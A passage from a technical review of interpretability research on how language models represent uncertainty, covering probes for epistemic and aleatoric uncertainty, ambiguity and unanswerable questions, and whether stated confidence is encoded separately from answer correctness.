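A simple control would be to give the third label to an arbitrary group, such as true statements about cities in Africa, and train the probe again. If the probe separated that group just as well, its accuracy on statements labelled neither true nor false would be weak evidence for a third class. Another check would be to look for clusters in the activations without using labels. Sharp clusters may be an artefact of the choice of statements, because the datasets contrast well-documented facts with complete inventions. Real knowledge comes in degrees, and facts that appear once or twice in the training data could fall between the clusters.

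### Larger models and newer facts

The 16 models in the original study have only 3 to 15 billion parameters. The graded-stability study extends the three-class probe to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Dies and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and the stability of its beliefs, so the method at least remains usable at that scale. But they used the same statements about invented names as the original study, and even these two models are much smaller than the leading ones in 2026.

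A more important gap is that no test has used facts later than the training data, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest for future work. Such facts, like which of two well-known clubs won a match, can involve ordinary names. A better version would test two models on the same statement, about an event that happened after the first model's training data ended but before the second's did. The statement should be neither true nor false for the first model and true for the second. The words would be identical, so odd names could not explain a difference. Ferrando and colleagues did something similar with the titles of new songs, but only to test whether models recognised the names. For whole statements, researchers would also have to leave out dates, because Kazei's results suggest that a recent year can prompt a model to decline.

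## Can a model's activations show why it is uncertain?

A model's activations can partly show why it is uncertain. Probes can detect whether the next word has only one right option or many, and they can identify several kinds of question that nobody could answer. It is much less clear that models have separate internal signals for different kinds of uncertainty, because many of these probes could succeed just by detecting what kind of text the model is processing.

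### Different reasons for the same entropy

Suppose a model gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each after "I tossed a fair coin and it landed on", and gives "5" and "6" 0.5 each after "The seventh decimal digit of √2 is". Both distributions have an entropy of 1 bit, but the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, since no amount of training would improve on 0.5. The uncertainty about the digit is epistemic, since a better model would give "5" a probability close to 1. The digit example is adapted from *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024), in which GPT-4o mini answered 6.

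Statisticians separate the two by imagining many versions of a model, each with different parameters θ that fit the training data:

H[y | x] = E_θ( H[y | x, θ] ) + I[y; θ | x]

The first term on the right is the average entropy within each version, which is the aleatoric part. The second is the mutual information between the output and the parameters. It measures how much the versions disagree, which is the epistemic part. With just two versions, the examples could come out like this:

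| | Version A | Version B | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin (heads, tails) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Digit (5, 6) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A deployed language model is only one version, and Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that such models have too many parameters for this calculation to be practical. They also stress that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the setting. For instance, the 2024 survey treats uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature as aleatoric, but a prompt that included today's weather would make the temperature easier to predict.

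Ambiguity is another source of uncertainty. A "biweekly" newsletter could have 26 issues a year or 104, and general knowledge about newsletters can't settle which the writer means, though asking the writer would. The √2 example may also be ambiguous, because √2 rounded to seven places is 1.4142136, which ends in 6. Other questions have no answer, such as whether Hamlet was left-handed, which Shakespeare never specified.

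*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that uncertainty measures based on a model's output work best when a question is clear and has a single answer. They overestimate uncertainty when several answers are valid. When the question is ambiguous, they underestimate it, because models pick one reading and answer it confidently.

### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked for the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in activations. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", only one continuation is right, so a model that hesitates lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural. Nobody can label every word of ordinary text this way, so they used a larger model to do it:

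1. They ran a small and a large model on the same text, mostly Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended.
2. They kept tokens where the small model's next-token entropy was within a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits.
3. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If it fell in the same band as the small model's, they labelled it aleatoric.
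4. They balanced the two classes, and also matched them on the token just before the prediction, so that a probe couldn't succeed by noticing a full stop.
5. They trained a linear probe on the small model's activations to predict the label.

The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so without the narrow band, a probe could do well by repeating the small model's own entropy. The table gives AUROCs for probes trained only on Wikipedia.

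| Test text | LLaMA 7B predicting 30B | LLaMA 7B predicting 65B | Pythia 1.4B predicting 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Question-and-answer sites | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| European Parliament | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia, using only the small model's entropy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

These figures exclude every token where the large model's entropy fell between the two classes. When Ahdritz and colleagues included such tokens, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair dropped from 85% to about 75%.

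The proxy is more reliable when the large model is confident than when it is unsure. If it is confident, the text probably contained something a model could learn, unless the large model had memorised the passage. If both models are unsure, several next words may fit, or neither model may know the fact. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their "aleatoric" class is a catch-all. They tried to build a cleaner test from prompts with one answer ("Stockholm is located in") and the same facts reversed, which have many ("Sweden is home to"), but couldn't get the models to behave as expected.

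The probe's success also has a simpler explanation. Every token in the test has an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, so the probe only needs to detect whether the next word is of a kind that the facts determine, such as a date or a surname. Combined with the entropy, this does indicate missing knowledge. But the kind of word is a property of the sentence, and a model could represent it without representing its own ignorance. Testing the probe on dates alone, some of which the large model knows and some of which it doesn't, would help to separate the two explanations.

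Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They gave the model the prompt with a candidate next word, then a document separator, then the prompt again. They expected a model that lacks a fact to accept the hint, and a model facing an open choice not to. For LLaMA 7B, this predicted the labels with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, but only 0.56 when they left out the separator. On the Pythia models, it did no better than the small model's entropy. So the kind of uncertainty affects how some models respond to hints, but not reliably.

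### Directions for four kinds of doubt

The labels in that experiment have only two values. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) proposed four directions, one each for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The directions were built from words rather than from labelled examples.

They started with 61 words that express doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "contradictory", and 348 that express certainty, such as "unquestionably". A separate language model sorted both lists into the four categories. To turn a word into a direction, they used the J-lens, a matrix that records how small changes in a middle layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. Applied in reverse, it gives the middle-layer direction that promotes a chosen word. The direction for category *c* is then

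b_c = norm(μ_c⁺ − μ_c⁻)

where μ_c⁺ and μ_c⁻ are the average directions for the doubt words and the certainty words, and "norm" scales a vector to length 1. Finally they adjusted the four directions to be perpendicular to one another. Projecting an activation onto them gives four numbers for each token.

Braun and colleagues tested three models that write out their reasoning before answering, on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They combined the four numbers into one score at the end of the reasoning and multiplied it by the average next-token entropy. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.69, close to the 0.71 of the full score. They therefore also compared only answers of similar length:

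| AUROC for predicting errors | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Entropy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Four directions | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Directions and entropy | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The full score worked just as well in the 77% of Gemma's reasoning texts that contained none of the doubt words, so the directions do more than count those words. They therefore carry information about errors, some of which entropy doesn't capture.

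However, this provides little evidence about *kinds* of uncertainty. The combined score treats the four directions alike, so swapping their names would not change it. The researchers made the directions perpendicular, so this property isn't evidence that the model separates the four kinds. The token-by-token display divides each token's reading into shares of the four categories, so it shows a mixture of uncertainties even at a token where the model has none.

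In a second, more informative experiment on Qwen3.5, Braun and colleagues wrote twelve pairs of prompts per category that differed only in whether the problem was present. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64, and the text then refers to the van being loaded as either "it" or "the morning van". They avoided words for uncertainty in the prompts, took the difference in average activations between the two versions, and looked up which words the resulting directions promote. The ambiguity direction promoted "ambiguous", the conflict direction "controversial" and "contentious", and the incompleteness direction mostly words for "cannot" and "unable", many of them in Chinese or Russian. Random directions promoted only fragments of text and code.

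The model's activations therefore differ between kinds of problem, even when the prompt doesn't name the problem. But the directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflict had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65, whereas unrelated directions would have similarities close to 0. If each direction consisted of a shared part and a part of its own, a cosine of 0.6 would mean that the shared part made up 60% of its squared length. Much of what the experiment found may be a general signal that something is wrong with the question.

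Braun and colleagues also applied their method to emotions, and tested whether the sadness direction detects sadness better than a direction for negative feeling in general. Among 1,262 comments that people had labelled negative, the sadness direction identified the sad ones with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for the general direction. The directions for the four kinds of uncertainty need the same sort of test, but the paper doesn't report one. Its categories also leave out chance, and the conflicts it studies are between documents quoted in the prompt. A model that learned both sides of the minimum-wage debate in training may represent that conflict differently, or not at all.

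Steering Qwen3.5 with the directions made it hesitate over simple questions, which suggests the directions affect its behaviour. Braun and colleagues give individual examples of this but do not count how often each direction produced its own kind of doubt.

### Directions for ambiguity

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, focused on ambiguity as a source of uncertainty. They used 907 pairs of sentences, each with an ambiguous sentence and a clear rewrite, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". They sorted the pairs into four types of ambiguity and, for each type, averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences. They did this in seven models with up to 70 billion parameters.

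To check the directions, they asked the model whether a sentence was ambiguous and computed

ψ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

Nikas and colleagues measured how much ψ differed between steering towards ambiguity and steering away from it. They then subtracted the average effect on clear sentences from the average effect on ambiguous ones. The result was largest in the lower-middle layers. They describe the steering as selective but weak.

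The selectivity matters because the activations came from just after the prompt had asked for a Yes or No. The directions could therefore encode an upcoming "Yes" instead of ambiguity, but then steering should move clear sentences about as much as ambiguous ones. It is harder to rule out that the directions partly encode how explicit a sentence is, because clear rewrites usually add words.

In one steering example, the model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. Without steering, it correctly answered 1935 and identified no ambiguity. With the ambiguity direction added, it called the question slightly ambiguous, and its confidence fell from 5 to 4 out of 5. It also made up a second reading, in which the question referred to a 15th Dalai Lama born in 1965.

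Nikas and colleagues then fine-tuned the models while penalising changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions. On a set of ambiguous questions, the calibration error of Llama-3.3-70B, roughly the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.543 to 0.090. Most of the reduction came from fine-tuning itself, since ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.127 and fine-tuning with random directions reached 0.136. The remaining gain is some evidence that the ambiguity directions matter for confidence. It isn't evidence that they represent ambiguity rather than doubt or difficulty, and the researchers say they did not compare these.

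For the same model, the steering direction that worked best on MMLU, a set of exam questions, came from ambiguities of scope, like the one in "The novel has not been banned in many schools". Few exam questions contain this kind of ambiguity, so this result also suggests that the direction may simply make the model less confident in general.

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) found that a few components of the activations were enough to detect ambiguous questions, and that these were the same in two datasets. Steering 100 of them made three models decline 29 to 58% of questions they had always answered before. But a model could decline because of any kind of uncertainty, whereas steering along a direction specific to ambiguity should make it ask what the user meant.

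### Can a probe detect unanswerable questions?

A 2026 forum study reports an apparent gap between what a model represents and what it does. The study used SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions of which about 31% are unanswerable, and recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the end of each prompt. By layer 15 of 32, a linear probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes). Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

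The study's own counts make this gap harder to interpret:

| | Answered | Abstained | Share abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 1,696 | 641 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable questions | 780 | 252 | 24.4% |

The model abstained slightly more often on questions that had answers, so its decision to abstain seems to have little to do with whether a question has an answer. An 8-billion-parameter model lacks many of the facts needed to answer trivia questions, so it may often have been right to abstain. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and Pacchiardi (2025) trained a different probe to predict from the question alone whether the model's answer will be correct. The probe's score correlated strongly with "I don't know" replies.

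Answering an unanswerable question isn't always a mistake either. SelfAware's unanswerable questions include philosophical and subjective ones, and a model can reasonably discuss the meaning of life without abstaining. This could explain another surprising result. On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay further towards the "unanswerable" end of the probe's direction than those it declined. Also, a small model judged which replies counted as abstentions, and a human checked only 15 replies.

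### Could wording alone explain the probe?

A probe could score very well on SelfAware by distinguishing quiz questions from forum questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), which introduced the dataset, took its answerable questions from the existing question sets SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. It chose questions close in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but this doesn't remove differences in style. According to *Know Your Limits* (2024), SelfAware's questions also come from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. The forum study did not compare its probe with a classifier that uses only the words of the question, which would be the obvious check.

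Even a probe that ignored style would not need access to the model's knowledge to identify SelfAware's unanswerable questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that recognising these questions is mainly reading comprehension. A model has to understand "What is the best colour?" to recognise that nobody can answer it, but it doesn't have to assess its own knowledge.

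Better-controlled datasets give a more favourable result. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had people write over 50,000 questions that a given passage doesn't answer, and asked them to make these look answerable. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) suggests that this is why models that see only the question can't use its wording to tell whether it is answerable, whereas the wording of some real search queries shows that they aren't, for example when they include "which of the following" with no list. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that probes on a Gemma 2 model were still 85 to 90% accurate on the 2018 questions. These probes must be detecting more than phrasing, most likely whether the passage contains the answer.

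Researchers disagree about how far such a signal generalises. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found that a single direction transferred better than a trained classifier on three of four datasets. Heindrich and colleagues tested more varied material. Their probe worked well on equations with a missing variable but badly on questions about a celebrity's age, which require the model to know the person. Some sparse autoencoder features did better on the celebrity questions, and others that worked there were not the ones selected using the passage data. The model doesn't seem to represent unanswerable questions in the same way when a sentence is missing from a passage as when a fact is missing from its memory.

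### Separate variables or the researchers' categories?

Researchers chose these categories of uncertainty. Braun and colleagues adapted theirs from work on databases. Ahdritz and colleagues used two classes because a large model can only be confident or not. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "too crude" for language models. As with the third class of statements, a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model divides uncertainty in the same way.

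The best evidence for distinct signals is the words that the matched prompts brought out in Qwen3.5, since neither the wording nor a trained classifier can easily explain them. But the directions overlap, and ambiguity directions lower confidence on unambiguous questions, which suggests one broad signal of doubt alongside information about what the text contains. A user could still learn from that information why the model is uncertain, even if the model never uses it for that purpose.

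An experiment could separate these possibilities by writing each question in four versions (clear, ambiguous, missing a fact, and with conflicting sources) and then steering the model with each direction while it answers the clear version. If the kinds of uncertainty are separate variables that the model uses, the ambiguity direction should produce a question about which meaning the user intended, the incompleteness direction a request for a missing fact, and the conflict direction a statement that sources disagree. If all three directions only produce hedging, they probably act through the same signal.

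## Is confidence in an answer stored separately from whether the answer is right?

Confidence is stored partly separately from correctness. The activations that drive a model's stated confidence differ from those that best predict whether its answer is right, and models use more than one kind of confidence when they decide whether to answer. There is much less evidence that a model stores correctness separately. Most of what correctness probes detect could be confidence, and researchers can recover much of the same information from the model's output.

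### Four quantities that can disagree

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. Researchers could measure four things:

| Quantity | How researchers measure it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability of the answer's tokens from the output | 0.4 for "Canberra" |
| Agreement | Sample several answers and compare their meanings | 7 of 10 mean Canberra |
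| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | "95%" |
| Correctness | Check the answer against a reference | Right |

The token probability is low here partly because the model could also have written "It's Canberra". Correctness is the only one of the four that depends on the world. If Australia moved its capital to Perth, the answer would become wrong without any change inside the model.

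A confidence measure is calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Researchers often improve calibration with temperature scaling, setting the temperature so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible on a separate set of questions.

### Measuring agreement with semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to measure uncertainty about meaning rather than wording. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, compute it in three steps:

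1. They sample ten answers to the same question.
2. They group answers that mean the same thing. A second model judges whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. They treat each group's share of the answers as its probability, p(C_k), and compute the entropy.

H_SE = −Σ_k p(C_k) log p(C_k)

Suppose the ten answers are "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" three times. The entropy is 1.28 nats over the four wordings but 0.61 nats over the two meanings, Canberra (0.7) and Sydney (0.3).

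Low semantic entropy doesn't guarantee a right answer. A model that output "Sydney" all ten times would have a semantic entropy of 0, and a strong but misleading association, like the one between Obama and Chicago, could make a model repeat a wrong answer that consistently.

### Training probes on uncertainty instead of correctness

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a single activation. They split the training questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that left the least variation in entropy within each group, then fitted a logistic regression. Training these probes requires no reference answers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe to predict whether the answer was correct.

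The probes identified high semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and did nearly as well before the model had written any of its answer. Some of the highest AUROCs came from a biomedical dataset with many yes/no questions. Answers to such questions have few possible meanings, so a probe could do well by recognising the type of question. A better test gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate of the entropy also fell, although it was trained without such passages.

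Kossen and colleagues then used both kinds of probe to detect wrong answers. When they trained the probes on three datasets and tested them on the fourth, the semantic entropy probes had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 10.5 points out of 100. On familiar tasks, the correctness probes did better for Llama-2-7B at most layers and on three of the four datasets, but across all the models the average differences were small and neither kind of probe was consistently better. On new tasks, neither kind was as accurate as sampling ten answers.

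One explanation is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. Another is that correctness probes learn facts about the training questions, such as which topics the model does badly on, that don't carry over to other questions. Kazei's results for Qwen3-1.7B fit the first explanation, since a model has to represent its decision to refuse in some form but needn't represent whether its answer is correct. Activations improved on prompt features by at most about 3 percentage points in predicting correctness, which is within the noise, and by 7.4 points in predicting whether the model would refuse or invent an answer.

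Later work also supports using training targets that come from the model's own state. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained models to state either their measured accuracy or a probe's estimate of it. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the calibration error was about 0.23 for models trained on measured accuracy and 0.11 for those trained on the probe's estimates. Most of the improvement came from the probe's ranking of the training examples. Models trained on the measured accuracy values, reassigned to follow that ranking, had an error of about 0.145.

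*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input for correctness probes. Raw activations were hard to beat on familiar datasets but lost much of their advantage on new ones, where simpler summaries, such as the ten highest token probabilities, held up better. Probes more flexible than linear ones generally transferred worse. The study varied the probe's input rather than its target, so it doesn't directly test the 2024 result, but it does suggest that a probe given thousands of numbers can easily learn quirks of its training questions.

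### How confidence affects the decision to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models, like people, may decline to answer when their confidence is low. They turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

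In the first phase, each model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling and called this probability calibrated confidence. In a separate pass, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

In the second phase, they added a fifth option for abstaining and told the models to choose it if they saw no clearly correct answer. Choices of "5" are easy to count, but choosing an option is a narrower behaviour than declining to answer in a conversation. They dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

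GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the fifth option available, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right, a modest gain for giving up more than half the questions. To find out what drove its decisions, Kumaran and colleagues fitted the model

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

where confidence comes from the first phase and difficulty is measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs. Confidence was by far the best predictor. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and each further 10 points of confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Even so, confidence alone gave a fit of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it left most of the variation unexplained.

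Stated confidence improved the predictions in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for calibrated confidence. This is surprising because stated confidence was the worse guide to whether an answer was right. The correlation between the two confidence measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

In a further experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given percentage. GPT-4o abstained more as this threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase affected its decisions about as much as the threshold did. But it didn't follow the instruction literally. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the instruction.

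### Steering a model towards or away from abstaining

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token of the prompt. They took questions the model had answered correctly with the fifth option available and computed the margin

m = (highest confidence in options 1 to 4) − (confidence in option 5)

The steering vector was the difference in average activations between 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of new questions. Steering raised this to 66.5% at the strongest setting in one direction and lowered it to 7.0% in the other. The vectors were at most 6% as long as the typical residual-stream vector, so this intervention was much smaller than the ones that made Gemma 2 refuse questions about famous people.

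The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given confidence. The 67% is less informative than it looks, because Gemma always chose the most probable option and so abstained whenever option 5 was more probable than any of the other four. A measure of how probability moved between option 5 and the others was therefore almost certain to explain most of the effect.

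A related problem is that the steering vector contains a preference against option 5 as well as confidence in an answer, because the model gave abstaining a low probability on the high-margin questions. A cleaner test would use a direction for confidence alone. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes another study by Kumaran that came close to this. Models answered and rated their confidence, then later decided whether to commit to the answer. Steering Gemma models along a direction specific to stated confidence affected whether they abstained. Stated confidence also predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness.

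### What activations contain just before the answer

The abstention study also trained probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer, using data from the first phase, when Gemma could not abstain. R² is the share of a quantity's variation that a probe explains, so 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe predicts | Best score | Gain over using only the other confidence measure |
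|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | R² = 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Calibrated confidence | R² = 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Correctness | AUROC = 0.59 | – |

The 0.58 and 0.59 are on different scales. An R² of 0.58 is a fairly strong result, whereas an AUROC of 0.59 is close to chance.

The gains in the last column suggest that the activations contain two largely independent kinds of information about confidence. It is unsurprising that the activations at this token predict calibrated confidence well, because the model computes its answer probabilities from them. Predicting stated confidence is more interesting, because the model gives it in a separate pass.

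The result for correctness was weak because these questions were hard for Gemma, and its calibrated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62. The researchers also found that information about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). Gemma's abstentions on these questions seem to depend on its confidence and not on hidden information about which answers are right.

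### When a model forms its stated confidence

A model could work out its stated confidence only when asked, or it could assess its answer as it gives it and retrieve that assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence for retrieval, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. They focused on two tokens, the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the confidence rating.

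Steering at the line break changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon changed it most in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token after the line break did nothing. The request for a rating comes after the line break, and information only moves from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the request.

Three more experiments support this account:

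- **Restoring an activation.** The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with average values, and Gemma's rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break brought back part of its confidence.
- **Swapping activations.** They moved the line-break activation from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, which lowered the rating. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had a much weaker effect, so the activation carries confidence as well as the content of the answer.
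- **Blocking attention.** With a short prompt, they stopped the colon from attending to the line break, and the rating changed in about 21% of cases. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token.

With the longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect. The researchers think the information can also travel through the many tokens in between. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in most of the tests on Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

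Measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model assesses how well the answer fits the question. The experiments show convincingly that the signal forms after the answer and contains more than token probabilities, but they are weaker evidence of what the model is assessing. The additional information could include how familiar the subject is or how hard that type of question tends to be.

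Intervening at the last token before the answer did not affect stated confidence, although activations there partly predicted it. The abstention study's R² of 0.39 was measured at the equivalent token in multiple-choice questions, so it shows that information about stated confidence is available that early, but not that the model uses the information from that token.

### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

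A model that forms its stated confidence separately might encode confidence and accuracy along different directions in its activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for these directions in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted the models to solve problems without mentioning confidence, and separately to rate their confidence without solving the problems.

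One probe was trained on activations from the first prompt to predict how often the model got each question right over 50 attempts. Another was trained on activations from the second prompt to predict the model's stated confidence rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached R² values of up to 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. The cosine similarity between their weight vectors was below 0.04 in every layer, so the vectors were almost perpendicular.

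Steering showed that Llama-3.1-8B uses a direction for stated confidence, moving its average rating on maths problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. The strongest steering vectors were three quarters as long as the typical activation, so they may have affected more than confidence. The vectors may also partly represent how cautious the model was told to be. To get a wide range of ratings for building them, Miao and Ungar added instructions such as to give most problems a confidence below 20. They then averaged the differences within each question, which cancels out variation in how well the model can solve each question but not the effect of these instructions.

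Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe's estimate to choose how strongly to steer each confidence rating, and the calibration error on maths problems fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The activations contained information about accuracy that the models' stated confidence did not reflect.

### Why perpendicular probe weights don't prove separate mechanisms

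A probe's weights describe how to predict a quantity, which can differ from how the activations change with it. Miao and Ungar used ridge regression, whose weights are

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ c

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, *c* contains each activation's covariance with the target, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight given to activations that rise and fall together.

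Suppose two neurons, *a* and *b*, have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and that stated confidence equals *a* and accuracy equals *b*. With λ at 0, the best weights are (1, 0) for predicting confidence and (0, 1) for predicting accuracy, so their cosine is 0. But because the neurons are correlated, the activations move on average along (1, 0.8) when confidence rises and along (0.8, 1) when accuracy rises. The cosine between those directions is 0.98.

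In Miao and Ungar's results, the relationship between confidence and accuracy depends on the prompt as well as on how researchers define the directions. For directions computed from differences in average activations, the cosine between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. The two main probes also used activations from different prompts, so their weights could differ even if the model had only one underlying signal.

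Noise also pushes the cosine towards 0. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of 0. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), the correctness directions for science exam questions and for biology questions in Qwen-2.5-1.5B had a cosine between −0.16 and 0.16. Yet the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 percentage points over a baseline, while the biology direction didn't raise it at all. The researchers suspect that the biology direction was noisy because it came from few examples. A simple control would be to train the same probe twice on separate questions. If the two sets of weights were also nearly perpendicular, a low cosine between confidence and accuracy would be little evidence that they are stored separately.

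Miao and Ungar recognised that comparing two weight vectors was not enough, so they found ten directions for stated confidence and ten for accuracy, and removed each set from the activations in turn. Removing the accuracy directions left 96 to 99% of the probe's R² for stated confidence. Removing the confidence directions left 72 to 96% of the R² for accuracy. These results are better evidence than the cosine that most of the information is separate, although the R² for accuracy fell by more than a quarter in some layers.

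One attention head can write along many directions at once, so the same mechanism could produce the directions for confidence and correctness even if they are fully separate. To find out whether the same components produce confidence and correct answers, researchers have to intervene on them.

### Interventions that change accuracy and confidence together

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) made such interventions in eight Llama and Gemma models. Their probe takes last-layer activations at the end of a question and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. To train it, they had the model answer each question 32 times and used the share of correct answers as the target.

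In one experiment, they replaced the subject of a question with zeros, then restored the original activations at one place in the model at a time. They predicted that each restoration would bring back the same share of the model's accuracy as of the probe's confidence:

(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

*m* is the probability of the correct answer's first token, and *p* is the probe's score. If restoring one activation recovers half the lost probability, it should also recover half the lost confidence. In most cases the prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in *m*.

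They also removed whole attention or neuron layers, one at a time. Layers that affected accuracy tended to affect the probe too, and this correlation was stronger than expected by chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. It was weaker than in the first experiment, with a median R² of 0.33. Removing an early or late layer can stop a model from writing coherent text, so some of these results may reflect general damage to the model.

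Teplica and colleagues conclude that the same parts of a model produce its answers and its uncertainty, at least when it recalls facts. They trained their probe to predict correctness, which makes this conclusion easier to reach. If an intervention removes the name of the Malaysian politician Abdullah Ahmad Badawi from a question about his religion, the model can no longer answer it. If the probe had learned to detect whether such information is present, its confidence estimate should fall too. The researchers also left out questions where the model gave the right answer a very low probability, which excludes many confident errors, the cases where confidence and correctness differ most clearly.

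Questions that contained their own answer were often an exception. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, "Google". The model may have been suppressing words that had just appeared in the question while still representing that it could answer.

These results are compatible with Miao and Ungar's. The *SCIURus* probe is closer to Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe than to stated confidence, which Teplica and colleagues didn't study. The same components could recall a fact and supply information about accuracy, while a later process produces the stated confidence.

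Some evidence suggests that correctness probes measure confidence. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe also tracks "I don't know" replies, as it would if it measured how sure the model was. In dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* found that a probe's score depended on which answer the model kept, which would not happen if the probe measured only correctness.

### How much activations add to the output

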